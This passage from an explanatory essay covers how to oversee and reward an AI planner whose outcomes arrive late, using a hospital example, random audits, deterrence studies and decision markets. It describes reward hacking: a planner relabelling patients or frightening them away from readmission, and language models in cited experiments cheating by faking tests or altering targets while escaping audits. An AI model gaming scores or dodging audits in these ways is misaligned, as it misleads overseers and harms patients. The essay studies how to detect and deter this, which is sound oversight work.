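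Liu and colleagues did something similar in Freeciv. After every four updates to the player, they proposed new reference positions from recently finished games and adopted them only if the resulting estimates still ranked other recent games reasonably well. This kept the estimates in line with the improving player's scores. The procedure didn't retrain the judge, so any type of position it overrated would have stayed overrated.

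They could make these checks often because a game finishes quickly. A hospital that re-estimates the link once a year may reward the phone calls for a year before the first correction. It can shorten this delay by testing early predictions against intermediate results, as Athey and colleagues also recommend. If the hospital predicts from 30-day figures that readmissions will be low by day 90 and they aren't, it has reason to stop relying on attendance nine months before the final score arrives. But a plan whose harm appears only in month ten will also pass that test, so the hospital still has to follow some plans to the end, including ones that looked unpromising at day 30.

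## What can a small random sample of long-run audits achieve?

Fifty long-run audits of randomly chosen plans can show that the forecasts for a thousand plans are too high on average, and by roughly how much. The audits are much less effective at stopping an AI system from cheating and will probably miss a rare disaster.

### How the audits correct the forecasts

Suppose a health authority oversees 1,000 hospitals, and each adopts a plan from the AI system. Recounting one hospital's readmissions from the original medical notes takes a team several weeks, so the authority can afford only 50 recounts. It could proceed like this:

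1. On day one, evaluators forecast every plan's final score. The forecasts set the system's reward, and the authority keeps a copy that nobody can change.
2. When the system has finished acting, the authority picks 50 plans by lottery.
3. An independent team measures the twelve-month results of those 50 plans.
4. The authority works out how far the 50 forecasts missed and corrects the forecasts for all 1,000 plans.

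The lottery has to take place after the system has acted. If the system knew in January which hospitals the team would visit, it could write honest plans for those 50 and relabel patients at the other 950.

The correction is

estimated average = average forecast for all plans + average of (result − forecast) for the audited plans

If the 1,000 forecasts average 70 and the audited plans score on average 12 points below their forecasts, the estimate is 70 − 12 = 58.

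Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and the results have one of 20. The standard error of the estimate from 50 audits is then 12/√50, or about 1.7 points. If the authority ignored the forecasts and averaged the 50 results, the standard error would be 20/√50, or about 2.8, and it would need about 139 audits to get down to 1.7. The authority therefore needs about 89 fewer audits with the forecasts, even though they are badly optimistic, because the standard error depends on how much the forecast errors vary and not on their average. If the evaluators overrated every plan by exactly 12 points, a single audit would be enough to correct all the forecasts.

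Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine-learning predictions. Their 95% confidence interval for an average is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σₑ²/n + σ_f²/N)

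Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors, n is the number of audits, σ_f is the standard deviation of the forecasts and N is the number of plans with forecasts only. The second term matters if the authority wants to generalize to similar plans, and it is small when N is large. If σ_f is 16, the interval runs from about 54.5 to 61.5.

The interval is valid however bad the forecasts are, as long as the audited plans are a random sample and the evaluators weren't trained on those plans' results. The authority can train its evaluators on this year's audits, but it then needs new audits to check the retrained evaluators.

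Very bad forecasts make the estimate less precise. If the errors had a standard deviation of 25, the standard error would be 3.5, which is worse than ignoring the forecasts. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting predictions according to their quality.

Taking 12 points off every forecast leaves the plans in the same order, so it doesn't change which ones training favours. To change that, the authority has to find out which kinds of plan the evaluators overrate most. Suppose 10 of the 50 audited plans introduced a new admissions category and fell 28 points short, while the other 40 fell 8 points short. Separate corrections would take 20 more points off plans that add a category. The standard error of that 20-point gap would be about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But somebody has to think of comparing plans with and without new categories, and if the authority tried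 100 such comparisons, it would expect about five to look significant by chance.

### Should the authority choose which plans to audit?

An authority can often learn more from the same number of audits by making some plans more likely to be selected. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) recommends measuring mostly the cases where the predicting model is uncertain and relying on the model where it is confident. To keep the estimate right on average, the authority must then divide each audited error by that plan's chance of being audited.

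Auditing plans less often when evaluators feel sure about them works badly if their confidence is misplaced. Suppose a plan has only a 1% chance of an audit for this reason, and an audit finds that it fell 30 points short. That plan counts as 100 plans in the estimate, so it lowers the estimated average for all 1,000 by three points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, warn that poor estimates of uncertainty can make targeted sampling less precise than plain random sampling. They propose mixing the two, with more plain random sampling when the uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

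Evaluators are more likely to have misplaced confidence in a plan when an AI planner produced it, because training favours plans that evaluators wrongly feel sure about. If the authority audited mainly the plans that looked doubtful, it would rarely check the ones evaluators wrongly trusted, so every plan should have a reasonable chance of being audited.

### Thousands of forecasts and 37 results

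The closest real example is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that examined claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how researchers collected forecasts of whether the claims would replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question would find the same pattern. They could run new studies for only a small fraction of the papers.

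*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two ways of getting people to forecast whether 3,000 of the papers would replicate. In one, participants answered paid surveys and traded in prediction markets. In the other, small groups discussed each claim, and the researchers combined their estimates mathematically. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

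With both the markets and the discussion groups, a claim that replicated had about a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than one that didn't. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%. With only 37 results, though, the markets' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%. The sample is large enough to conclude that the forecasts contain information about which claims replicate, but too small to show which method is better.

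The replications also showed that three AI systems, described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, couldn't distinguish the claims that replicated from the ones that didn't. The systems were built to predict the experts' assessments, and their scores matched the pattern of human judgements modestly well, so comparison with human opinion could have hidden this failure.

Later automated forecasters did better, though not consistently. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) reports a three-round public contest. A useful forecaster needs a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

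| Round | Claims with results | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 |

In the third round, the claims teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted. Someone who stopped checking after the second round would have trusted the forecasts too much, so a hospital authority should expect to keep auditing every year.

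A single audited result still depends heavily on luck. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether a claim holds up. Likewise, results from 50 audited hospitals can support a conclusion about the average forecast, even though no single hospital's result is enough to tell whether its plan was good.

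### Why the records that already exist aren't enough

The authority may need audits because, without other knowledge, it can't spot cheating in the scores it already collects. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for systems that earn a reward whenever an automatic check accepts their answer. They assume that the check accepts all the right answers and possibly some wrong ones.

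The proof compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The check gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training goes the same way and leaves the same records. Any alarm that relies on those records therefore goes off as often when nothing is wrong as when the system is cheating. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of some right ones.

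An audit breaks the tie because it shows whether an answer was correct. Moya and colleagues built a training correction from audits of some answers, and in experiments that included a language model, it reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward.

In the hospital example, a recorded score of 80 could mean excellent care or relabelled patients, and the authority couldn't tell which even with a thousand more recorded scores. But the proof assumes that nobody knows anything beyond the check's results. A doctor who noticed readmissions halve in the same week that a new admissions category appeared would have good reason to be suspicious.

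### Can the threat of an audit prevent cheating?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh what they gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. If cheating gains G and an audit happens with probability p, cheating stops paying when the penalty is larger than

G / p

Relabelling earns 15 points more than the honest plan. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty has to exceed 15/0.05 = 300 points to deter it, which is 20 times the gain. If auditors recognise relabelling only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 600 points.

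Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose areas containing 283 of the villages and told their officials, before construction began, that an audit was certain.

He had separate engineers, rather than the auditors, measure the effect. They dug ten holes in each finished road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyed local prices and wages. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing in honest construction. Nobody told the villages about this survey until the engineers arrived.

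In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads' main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The evidence for the roads alone is a little weak, with a p-value of 0.058, and the fall was only 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the fall was 9.1 points, with a p-value of 0.034. Villages that had an audit during construction did no better than villages still waiting for one, which suggests that the threat of an audit was what reduced the missing spending.

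The comparison villages are the more relevant group for an authority that plans to audit 5% of its hospitals, because they faced a 4% chance of an audit. More than a quarter of the money was still missing in those villages. The experiment doesn't show how much would have gone missing with no audits.

Even when audits were certain, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, which doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and usually the auditors just read out their findings at a village meeting. Officials facing audits also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. An AI system audited for relabelling might similarly switch to writing frightening discharge letters.

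Brazil tried a smaller increase in audit risk. Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, report that the federal audit agency warned 120 randomly chosen municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited purchasing money involved in corruption fell by about ten percentage points, although officials may have moved some of the corruption to funds or years that the auditors didn't examine.

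The quality of health services didn't detectably improve. Patients still reported absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours. Litschig and Zamboni suggest two reasons. Officials who rig a purchase can go to prison, while health workers risk at most their jobs. Purchasing also leaves a paper trail, whereas a clinic's staff can deny that it closed early. A hospital authority should therefore expect the threat of audits to work better against relabelling, which leaves evidence in the notes, than against careless treatment.

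Brazil has long used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. The government draws them in public, alongside the national lottery, and sends 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with ones that had been audited before, and found about 8% less corruption in the second group. Corruption also fell by 7.5% in places with local media when a neighbouring municipality was audited, apparently because mayors learned from the news that audits were a real risk.

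The 8% reduction is the effect of having been audited, beyond any effect of the lottery itself, which already covered every eligible municipality. Using a model of mayors' choices, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. They found no reduction in mismanagement.

These officials could respond to a penalty they had only heard about, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changes an AI system's behaviour only through penalties applied during training. If the system writes 20 relabelling plans and each has a 5% chance of an audit, there is a 36% chance that none is audited. Training will then strengthen the relabelling as though there were no penalty. A more capable system might reason about the threat in advance, but it might also work out which plans the auditors are unlikely to catch.

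### What happens when audits set the reward?

The authority could instead build the audited results into the reward. Let f be the forecast, Y the result and p the audit rate. A plan that escapes the lottery earns f, and an audited plan earns

f + (Y − f) / p

Dividing the forecast error found in an audit by the audit probability, p, makes the reward equal the actual outcome, Y, on average. Suppose a plan has a forecast of 70, a result of 58, and a 5% chance of being audited. The error is −12, and dividing it by 0.05 gives −240. The plan's reward is 70 without an audit and 70 − 240 = −170 with one, so its average reward is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × (−170) = 58.

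The reward is right on average but very noisy. Its standard deviation for this plan is about 52 points, even though the plan and its result never change. Training has to detect a difference of only 15 points between the honest plan and the relabelling plan. Correcting the forecasts for their average error beforehand would reduce the noise, because the audits would find smaller errors.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from this kind of noise. They trained one language model on programming problems, where it could cheat by supplying its own test function, and another on number puzzles, where it could cheat by changing the target number. A basic check accepted both tricks, and a thorough check caught them. The models were already cheating in about a quarter of their attempts, and the researchers limited the thorough check to 33% of passing programs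 and 28% of passing puzzle answers.

On the puzzles, dividing the correction by the audit rate reduced cheating, but the resulting models scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on new puzzles than models trained with the researchers' own method on the same audit budget. A second method that was also right on average did about as badly. Checking every passing answer gave scores within about two points of the researchers' method, which suggests that noise and the choice of answers to audit caused the lower scores.

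Their own method takes advantage of how the training works. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so a successful cheat gets a bigger boost when few other attempts pass. With k passes among K attempts, the boost to each pass is

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

For 16 attempts, this comes to 2.56 when two pass and 0.56 when twelve pass. The researchers therefore audited the problems with the fewest passes first. They also set the reward for a detected cheat as far below failure as success was above it. On the programming problems, success earned 3.5, failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5.

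Cheating on those problems dropped to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Random audits with the same penalty and the same budget rule left it at 36% to 56% late in training. Becker's arithmetic helps to explain why. With a third of passing answers audited at random, a cheat earned on average

0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) ≈ 1.5

An honest failure earned only 0.5, so the model still gained by cheating whenever it couldn't solve the problem.

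An enormous penalty doesn't easily make up for auditing only a small sample, because many training methods rescale the rewards within each group of attempts. With 16 attempts, a detected cheat's rescaled reward can't fall below −3.75, whether the penalty is 300 points or three million. As the penalty grows, each of the other 15 attempts, including any cheats that escaped the audit, ends up with about +0.25.

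A hospital can't copy the researchers' method, because it carries out one plan instead of 16 and its thorough check takes a year. Developers of large models can get closer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run in which developers regularly audited records of their AI agents' work, repaired the tasks that allowed cheating and set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but that figure excludes any cheating the graders didn't recognise.

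Researchers also study the more general problem of learning when a system observes only some of its rewards. In a *monitored Markov decision process*, the system's own actions can affect whether it observes the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) discusses training a model to fill in the missing rewards, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers systems that plan which rewards to observe. Letting a system choose makes sense when the only problem is that measurement is expensive. A hospital planner shouldn't have this control, because it could direct the auditors towards its honest plans.

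### Why an unbiased reward brings back manipulation

Putting audits into the reward creates another problem besides noise. If the reward equals the measured result on average, the system has the same incentives as if it had waited for every result. The table shows this for plans from the earlier sections at a 5% audit rate. Usual care scores 60, so an honest recount of the relabelling plan would also give 60.

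| Plan | Forecast | Result the auditors report | Reward without an audit | Reward with an audit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Relabelling, auditors copy the recorded score | 60 | 80 | 60 | 460 | 80 |
| Relabelling, auditors recount from the notes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Frightening letters | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If the auditors copy the hospital's own figure, relabelling beats the honest plan by 15 points, the same margin as under an outcome reward. A proper recount removes that advantage but doesn't solve the problem of the letters, because they really do keep patients away.

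If training also lets the audited result count towards January's decisions, MONA's protection against tricks prepared months ahead is gone.

A safer arrangement is to leave each plan's forecast reward unchanged and use the audits to train the evaluators, so that a plan's result never changes its own reward. Manipulation could still return over several years, because evaluators who learn from inflated results will start to forecast high scores for plans with new admissions categories. But this happens only through the evaluators' judgement, and they can ask why those plans score so well.

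### Rare disasters

Random audits are good at estimating averages and bad at finding exceptions. If b of the 1,000 plans are dangerous and each has a 5% chance of an audit, the chance of auditing at least one of them is about

1 − 0.95ᵇ

| Dangerous plans among 1,000 | Chance that 50 audits include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

A clean record also gives only limited reassurance. If 1% of a very large set of plans were dangerous, 300 random audits would still find none of them about 5% of the time. So 300 clean audits can rule out a rate much above 1%, but a 1% rate across 10,000 hospitals would mean 100 dangerous plans. The authority would need about 3,000 clean audits to lower the limit to 0.1%.

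These figures hold only if an audit always recognises a dangerous plan, but auditors at a single hospital could easily miss a small rise in deaths. Audits come too late for decisions such as closing an emergency department, which need checks before anyone acts. The authority can also investigate any suspicious plan, as long as it leaves those investigations out of the average, since suspicious plans aren't a random sample.

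### Running the lottery

Selection has to be unpredictable, and the people involved must be able to see that nobody rigged it. Brazil's public draw achieves both. Drawing the sample late works only if all 1,000 hospitals keep the original notes, because auditors can't recount discarded records.

The auditors shouldn't depend on the AI system or on the hospital's own figures. Olken's engineers, for example, dug up the road instead of relying on receipts. Brazil's auditors work in teams, earn good salaries and get their jobs through competitive exams, which makes them harder to bribe. They also don't choose which projects to inspect.

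Even independent auditors may not do the work properly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who label data with an AI tool's help when nobody can observe their effort. It chooses both how often to check their work and which cases they label, under a single budget. If hospital auditors simply approved an AI summary of the medical notes, the authority would learn little beyond what the summary contained, so it should have a second team repeat some of the recounts.

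Checklists can distort behaviour too. *Can Audits Backfire?*, a study of public purchasing in Chile, points out that auctions involve more steps than direct contracts and leave more paperwork for auditors to fault. Auditing by checklist may therefore discourage officials from using auctions, even though they are more carefully regulated. A hospital that documents every readmission decision could likewise receive more criticisms than one that documents nothing.

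The authority should decide in advance how to treat missing results. Olken had to leave out about 12% of the villages, including some that had asphalted their roads and refused to let the engineers break the surface. He checked that these gaps were unrelated to which villages expected an audit. An AI system might learn to create such gaps, so if a hospital can't produce its notes, the authority should assume a bad result instead of drawing a replacement.

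The audits also have to last long enough for the important effects to appear. A plan that exhausts its nurses may look good at month twelve and fail when they resign in the second year. The authority could follow all 50 plans for a year and a random ten of them for three years, though ten plans would give only a rough estimate of the later effects.

Audits cannot cover the plans that hospitals turned down, because those plans have no results. Learning how they would have turned out would take a separate lottery that sometimes decides which plan a hospital carries out.

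## Can forecasters be paid to be truthful about plans that are never carried out?

A hospital can pay forecasters to be truthful about every plan, but only if it sometimes carries out a plan with a worse forecast. It has to choose the plan by a weighted lottery and pay more for forecasts about the chosen plan if that plan was unlikely to be picked. Schemes without a lottery either ensure honesty only about the plan the hospital chooses or pay forecasters for matching someone else's judgement.

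Honesty about rejected plans matters more for training an AI system than for running a hospital. A hospital board only needs to know which plan is best, but training can use every plan's score. Suppose the system drafts four plans for one hospital, with forecast scores of 65, 60, 50 and 45. If training compares each plan with the group's average of 55, the rewards are +10, +5, −5 and −10. The hospital carries out at most one plan, so nobody ever checks the other three forecasts, even though they affected the system's training just as much.

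### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In this design, the hospital opens a separate market for each plan, where forecasters bet on whether the plan will succeed if the hospital carries it out. For simplicity, a plan counts as a success if the hospital's score reaches 70. When trading ends, the hospital picks the plan forecast as most likely to succeed and cancels the bets on the others.

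Hanson also devised a way to pay the traders. Anyone can change a market's current forecast. Once the result is known, they receive the squared error of the old forecast minus the squared error of their own, so they lose money if they made the forecast worse. In an ordinary prediction market, where the forecast doesn't affect what happens, someone who trades once expects to earn the most by moving the forecast to what they believe.

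### How a lie can pay

Suppose the current forecasts give plan A a 60% chance of success and plan B a 50% chance. An expert knows that the forecast for A is right but that B's true chance is only 10%.

If the expert corrects B's forecast to 10%, the hospital carries out plan A and cancels the bets on B. The expert hasn't improved A's forecast, so they earn nothing for knowing that B is a bad plan.

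Now suppose the expert moves A down to 5% and B down to 10%. The hospital carries out plan B, and the expert collects an expected payment of

(0.5 − 0.1)² − (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.16

The hospital never carries out plan A, so no result can expose the lie about it. Patients get a plan with a 10% chance of success instead of one with a 60% chance.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule keeps traders honest in such a market if the hospital always picks the plan with the highest forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, repeat their example, in which the trader lies by exaggerating. The forecasts are 80% for A and 30% for B, and the trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 75%. An honest trader again earns nothing. If the trader raises B to 81%, the hospital picks B and the trader expects to earn about 0.20. The false forecast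 can also last, because a later trader who lowers B to 75% makes the hospital switch to A, which cancels the bets on B, so that trader earns nothing for the correction.

### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a remedy. The hospital draws the plan by lottery, giving every plan some chance, and divides each payment by the chance that the chosen plan had. If plan B's chance is d, the expert collects on B with probability d, but the payment is 1/d times as large:

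d × (improvement in B's forecast ÷ d) = improvement in B's forecast

The same holds for plan A. The expert therefore expects to earn the sum of the improvements on both plans, whatever the chances in the lottery, and so gains nothing by shifting them.

| Expert's forecasts | Expected payment if the hospital picks the highest forecast | Expected payment with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 60%, B 10% | 0 | 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 |
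| Lie: A 5%, B 10% | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14 |

The 0.30 is the cost of moving A from the correct 60% to 5%, since (0.05 − 0.6)² is about 0.30.

Choosing plans by lottery doesn't keep forecasters truthful unless the payments are also right. Chen and Kash consider a hospital that picks each plan with a probability proportional to its forecast and pays traders by a scoring rule that would keep a single expert honest. Suppose the forecasts for two plans are 80% and 70%, and a new trader agrees with both. That trader can expect to earn the most by changing both to 75%, and then the hospital can't tell which plan is better. Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to change the forecasts back.

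Chen and colleagues also proved that every plan must have some chance of being picked in the lottery. Suppose the hospital will never carry out plan C. One forecaster believes C has a 20% chance of success, and another believes it has a 70% chance. Both will see the same results, so no payment based on results can give each of them a reason to report what they believe.

The guarantee of truthfulness applies only to each trade considered on its own. As in ordinary prediction markets, someone who trades repeatedly might mislead other traders early on and profit by correcting them later.

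### What the lottery costs

Suppose the hospital picks plan A 98% of the time and plan B 2% of the time. Its overall chance of success falls only from 60% to 59%, but it has to multiply payments on plan B by 50.

If a squared error of 1 is worth £100, the honest expert still expects to earn £16 on average for correcting B, but has a 98% chance of earning nothing, a 1.8% chance of earning £1,200 and a 0.2% chance of owing £2,800. The theory assumes forecasters care only about their average earnings, but few people would study a plan carefully on these terms.

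Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows how to run the same scheme with contracts that traders pay for in advance, so the hospital never has to collect £2,800 from anyone. At the starting forecast, a contract on plan B failing costs 50p and pays £50 if the hospital carries out B and B fails. The expert expects to get back 90p on average but loses the 50p more than 98% of the time.

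The hospital also needs a budget for the rare large payments. If, given the final forecasts, it could owe up to £25 on a plan before dividing by the plan's chance in the lottery, and it has £1,000 to spend, that chance must be at least 2.5%. The hospital's maximum loss grows without limit as the minimum chance for a plan approaches zero.

An AI planner makes this worse because it can draft so many plans. If there are 20 plans and each of the 19 less promising ones has a 2% chance of being chosen, the hospital would carry out a less promising plan 38% of the time. To keep that total at 2%, it would have to give each of them a chance of about one in 950 and multiply payments by 950.

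Forecasters may also doubt that the hospital will follow the lottery. If the lottery picks plan B, the board knows that A is better and has good reason to overrule the draw. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". If forecasters expect the board to overrule the lottery, they can again profit from the original lie.

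A health authority with 1,000 hospitals could make a more believable commitment. If it faced the same choice at all of them and held a separate draw for each, about 20 hospitals would carry out plan B. The expert's expected earnings would be £16,000, with a standard deviation of about £6,400, so a knowledgeable expert would usually profit. The authority would also learn how a plan with a poor forecast turns out. But patients at those 20 hospitals would get a plan that the authority believes is worse, and no authority should use the lottery for a plan that might kill people.

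### Asking one expert for a recommendation

The hospital can avoid the lottery if it consults a single expert and gives them a stake in success. Othman and Sandholm's payment rule for one expert amounts to a bonus of 1 if the chosen plan succeeds, minus the squared error of the expert's forecast for that plan. If the plan's true chance of success is p, an honest expert expects to earn p². That is 0.36 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the expert wants the hospital to choose A.

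This bonus doesn't work in a market that pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast. The old and new forecasts would both earn it, so it cancels out when the hospital subtracts one score from the other.

Suppose an expert recommends a plan to a hospital and predicts its result, and the hospital always follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* works out everything the hospital can learn this way. If the hospital pays for accuracy alone, the expert does best by recommending the plan that is easiest to predict. A plan certain to fail has an expected squared error of 0, compared with 0.24 for one with a 60% chance of success.

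Researchers have proved that if payments keep the expert's recommendation honest, they can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the result, its expected utility, which is its average value to the hospital. Every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the plan.

Suppose the hospital values each point of its final score equally and offers 100 shares, each paying 1p for every point. The first share costs 1p, the second 2p, and so on up to £1 for the hundredth. An expert who expects a score of 65 buys 65 shares, because the next one would cost more than its expected payout, so the number of shares bought reveals the forecast. The expert spends £21.45 and expects to get back £42.25, an expected profit of £20.80. Recommending a plan with an expected score of 60 would bring an expected profit of only £17.70, so the expert prefers to recommend the better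 plan.

The hospital can't use these payments to find out how risky the plan is. One plan might always score about 60, while another scores 20 half the time and 100 the other half. Both average about 60, so the expert buys 60 shares either way. The hospital can ask about the risk, and the expert has no reason to lie, but no financial reason to work out the answer. A payment for accuracy about risk would tempt the expert to recommend whichever plan has the most predictable risk.

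Shares also give the expert the same incentives as an outcome reward. An expert who foresees that relabelling patients will raise the recorded score to 80 makes £31.60 by recommending it. If there are several experts, the hospital must prevent anyone from buying shares that pay out when the plan does badly, because an expert who held them would gain from recommending a bad plan.

### Predicting a sealed verdict

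*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes paying forecasters to predict something that has already been decided. Suppose an independent panel reviews one of the hospital's plans and seals its verdict, "promising" or "unpromising", in an envelope. Forecasters predict what the verdict would be for each plan, without knowing which one the panel reviewed. The hospital then opens the envelope, pays them, and carries out whichever plan looks best. The payments don't depend on that choice, so the forecasters gain nothing by influencing it. They are also paid immediately instead of at month twelve.

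The hospital can work backwards from a predicted verdict to a plan's chance of success. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, the equivalent of the verdict is "promising" for two-thirds of plans that would succeed and one-third of plans that would fail. A forecaster who gives a plan a chance p should therefore predict "promising" with probability

(2/3) × p + (1/3) × (1 − p) = (1 + p) / 3

The predicted verdict is 53% for plan A and 37% for plan B. Predictions of the verdict move only a third as far as predictions of the result, which weakens the reward for knowledge. Correcting B's chance from 50% to 10% moves the predicted verdict from 50% to 37%, which earns about 0.018, one-ninth of the 0.16 available for predicting the result itself. The hospital would have to pay nine times as much to give the same incentive.

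The simulated forecasters were three simple learning programs, each with different information about two options. The decision-maker was also learning, from the result of the option chosen in each round. After about five million rounds, its decisions were as good as those of a calculation that used all the information at once. A hospital couldn't collect five million results, but it wouldn't need to if it already knew how reliable its panel was.

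If the hospital has no panel, it can pay one adviser a share of the plan's results and use the adviser's opinion as the verdict. It can also reward two reviewers for agreeing and penalize them for agreeing regardless of the plan. All these versions fail if the people who supply the verdict collude with the forecasters.

When an AI system writes the plans, a shared mistake seems at least as dangerous as collusion. If a plan's confident wording impresses the panel, forecasters will earn the most by predicting that it does, and a forecaster who sees through the wording will lose money by acting on that judgment.

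### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to questions that resolve too late or never. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person for getting close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, each person does best by trying to find the truth too.

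They tested the incentive with an online survey that asked people to forecast COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices just over three weeks ahead. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a random prize draw. In this table, lower numbers mean better accuracy, and the unit is the standard deviation of the third group's results.

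| Group | People | Median accuracy, middle forecasts | Median accuracy, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for closeness to the real result | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the prize for predicting the panel worked as well as the prize for predicting reality. On the second measure, which also counted people's high and low estimates, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). People put similar effort into both, with typical completion times of 44 and 41 minutes.

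The experiment is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they respect. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it is closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, because the participants weren't two teams predicting each other. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy on the real results.

A second study used the full method. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with no new policy and under each of 13 possible policies or policy bundles. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged on recommendations that hold up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe what the unused policies would have done, so the study shows that the method is practical but not that its forecasts were right.

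Forecasters can also be rewarded for agreeing on a bad answer. In one example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Their solution depends on everyone knowing that at least one participant will do the research properly.

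Private knowledge is another difficulty, because few people will find an AI planner's best-hidden tricks. If one forecaster discovers that a hospital plan depends on relabelling, reporting it pays only if the other team is likely to discover this too. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each person has a 10% chance of finding such a fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time. A team of 12, like the ones in their second study, would miss it 28% of the time.

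### Turning the forecasts into a reward

A health authority could use a decision market to train its planner like this:

1. The AI system drafts several plans, and the authority removes any that it would refuse to carry out.
2. Forecasters predict the final score of each remaining plan.
3. The closing forecasts set the system's rewards on the same day.
4. The authority picks a plan by lottery, with the best chance for the plan with the highest forecast.
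5. At month twelve, the authority pays the forecasters according to that plan's result, divided by the chance it had in the lottery.

Plans that are removed and never carried out need a fixed low reward, because nobody has a financial reason to forecast their consequences carefully. Forecasters should be paid based on a score that independent auditors have recounted, so that nobody profits from forecasting a relabelled score.

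The lottery also helps against persuasive plans. The oversold plan from earlier has a forecast of 85 but would score 50, while the honest plan's forecast of 65 is correct. Correcting the oversold plan's forecast matters most for training, but under Hanson's original rules, a trader who does so earns nothing, because the authority then chooses the honest plan and cancels the bets on the oversold one. With the lottery, the trader expects to profit from the correction.

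A system rewarded on forecasts has no direct reason to tamper with the month-twelve score unless it can trade in the market or receives a share of the forecasters' winnings. Forecasts can also go wrong when traders have something to gain outside the market, or when a plan's adoption is a sign of how the hospital is doing.

### When the forecasters are AI models

AI models could forecast every plan with little compute. A developer can train them to maximise their average payment, so they would still make forecasts despite a 98% chance of earning nothing. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision-market payments to software agents that hold different information. But multiplying rare payments by 50 would make training very noisy, as it does when audits set the reward.

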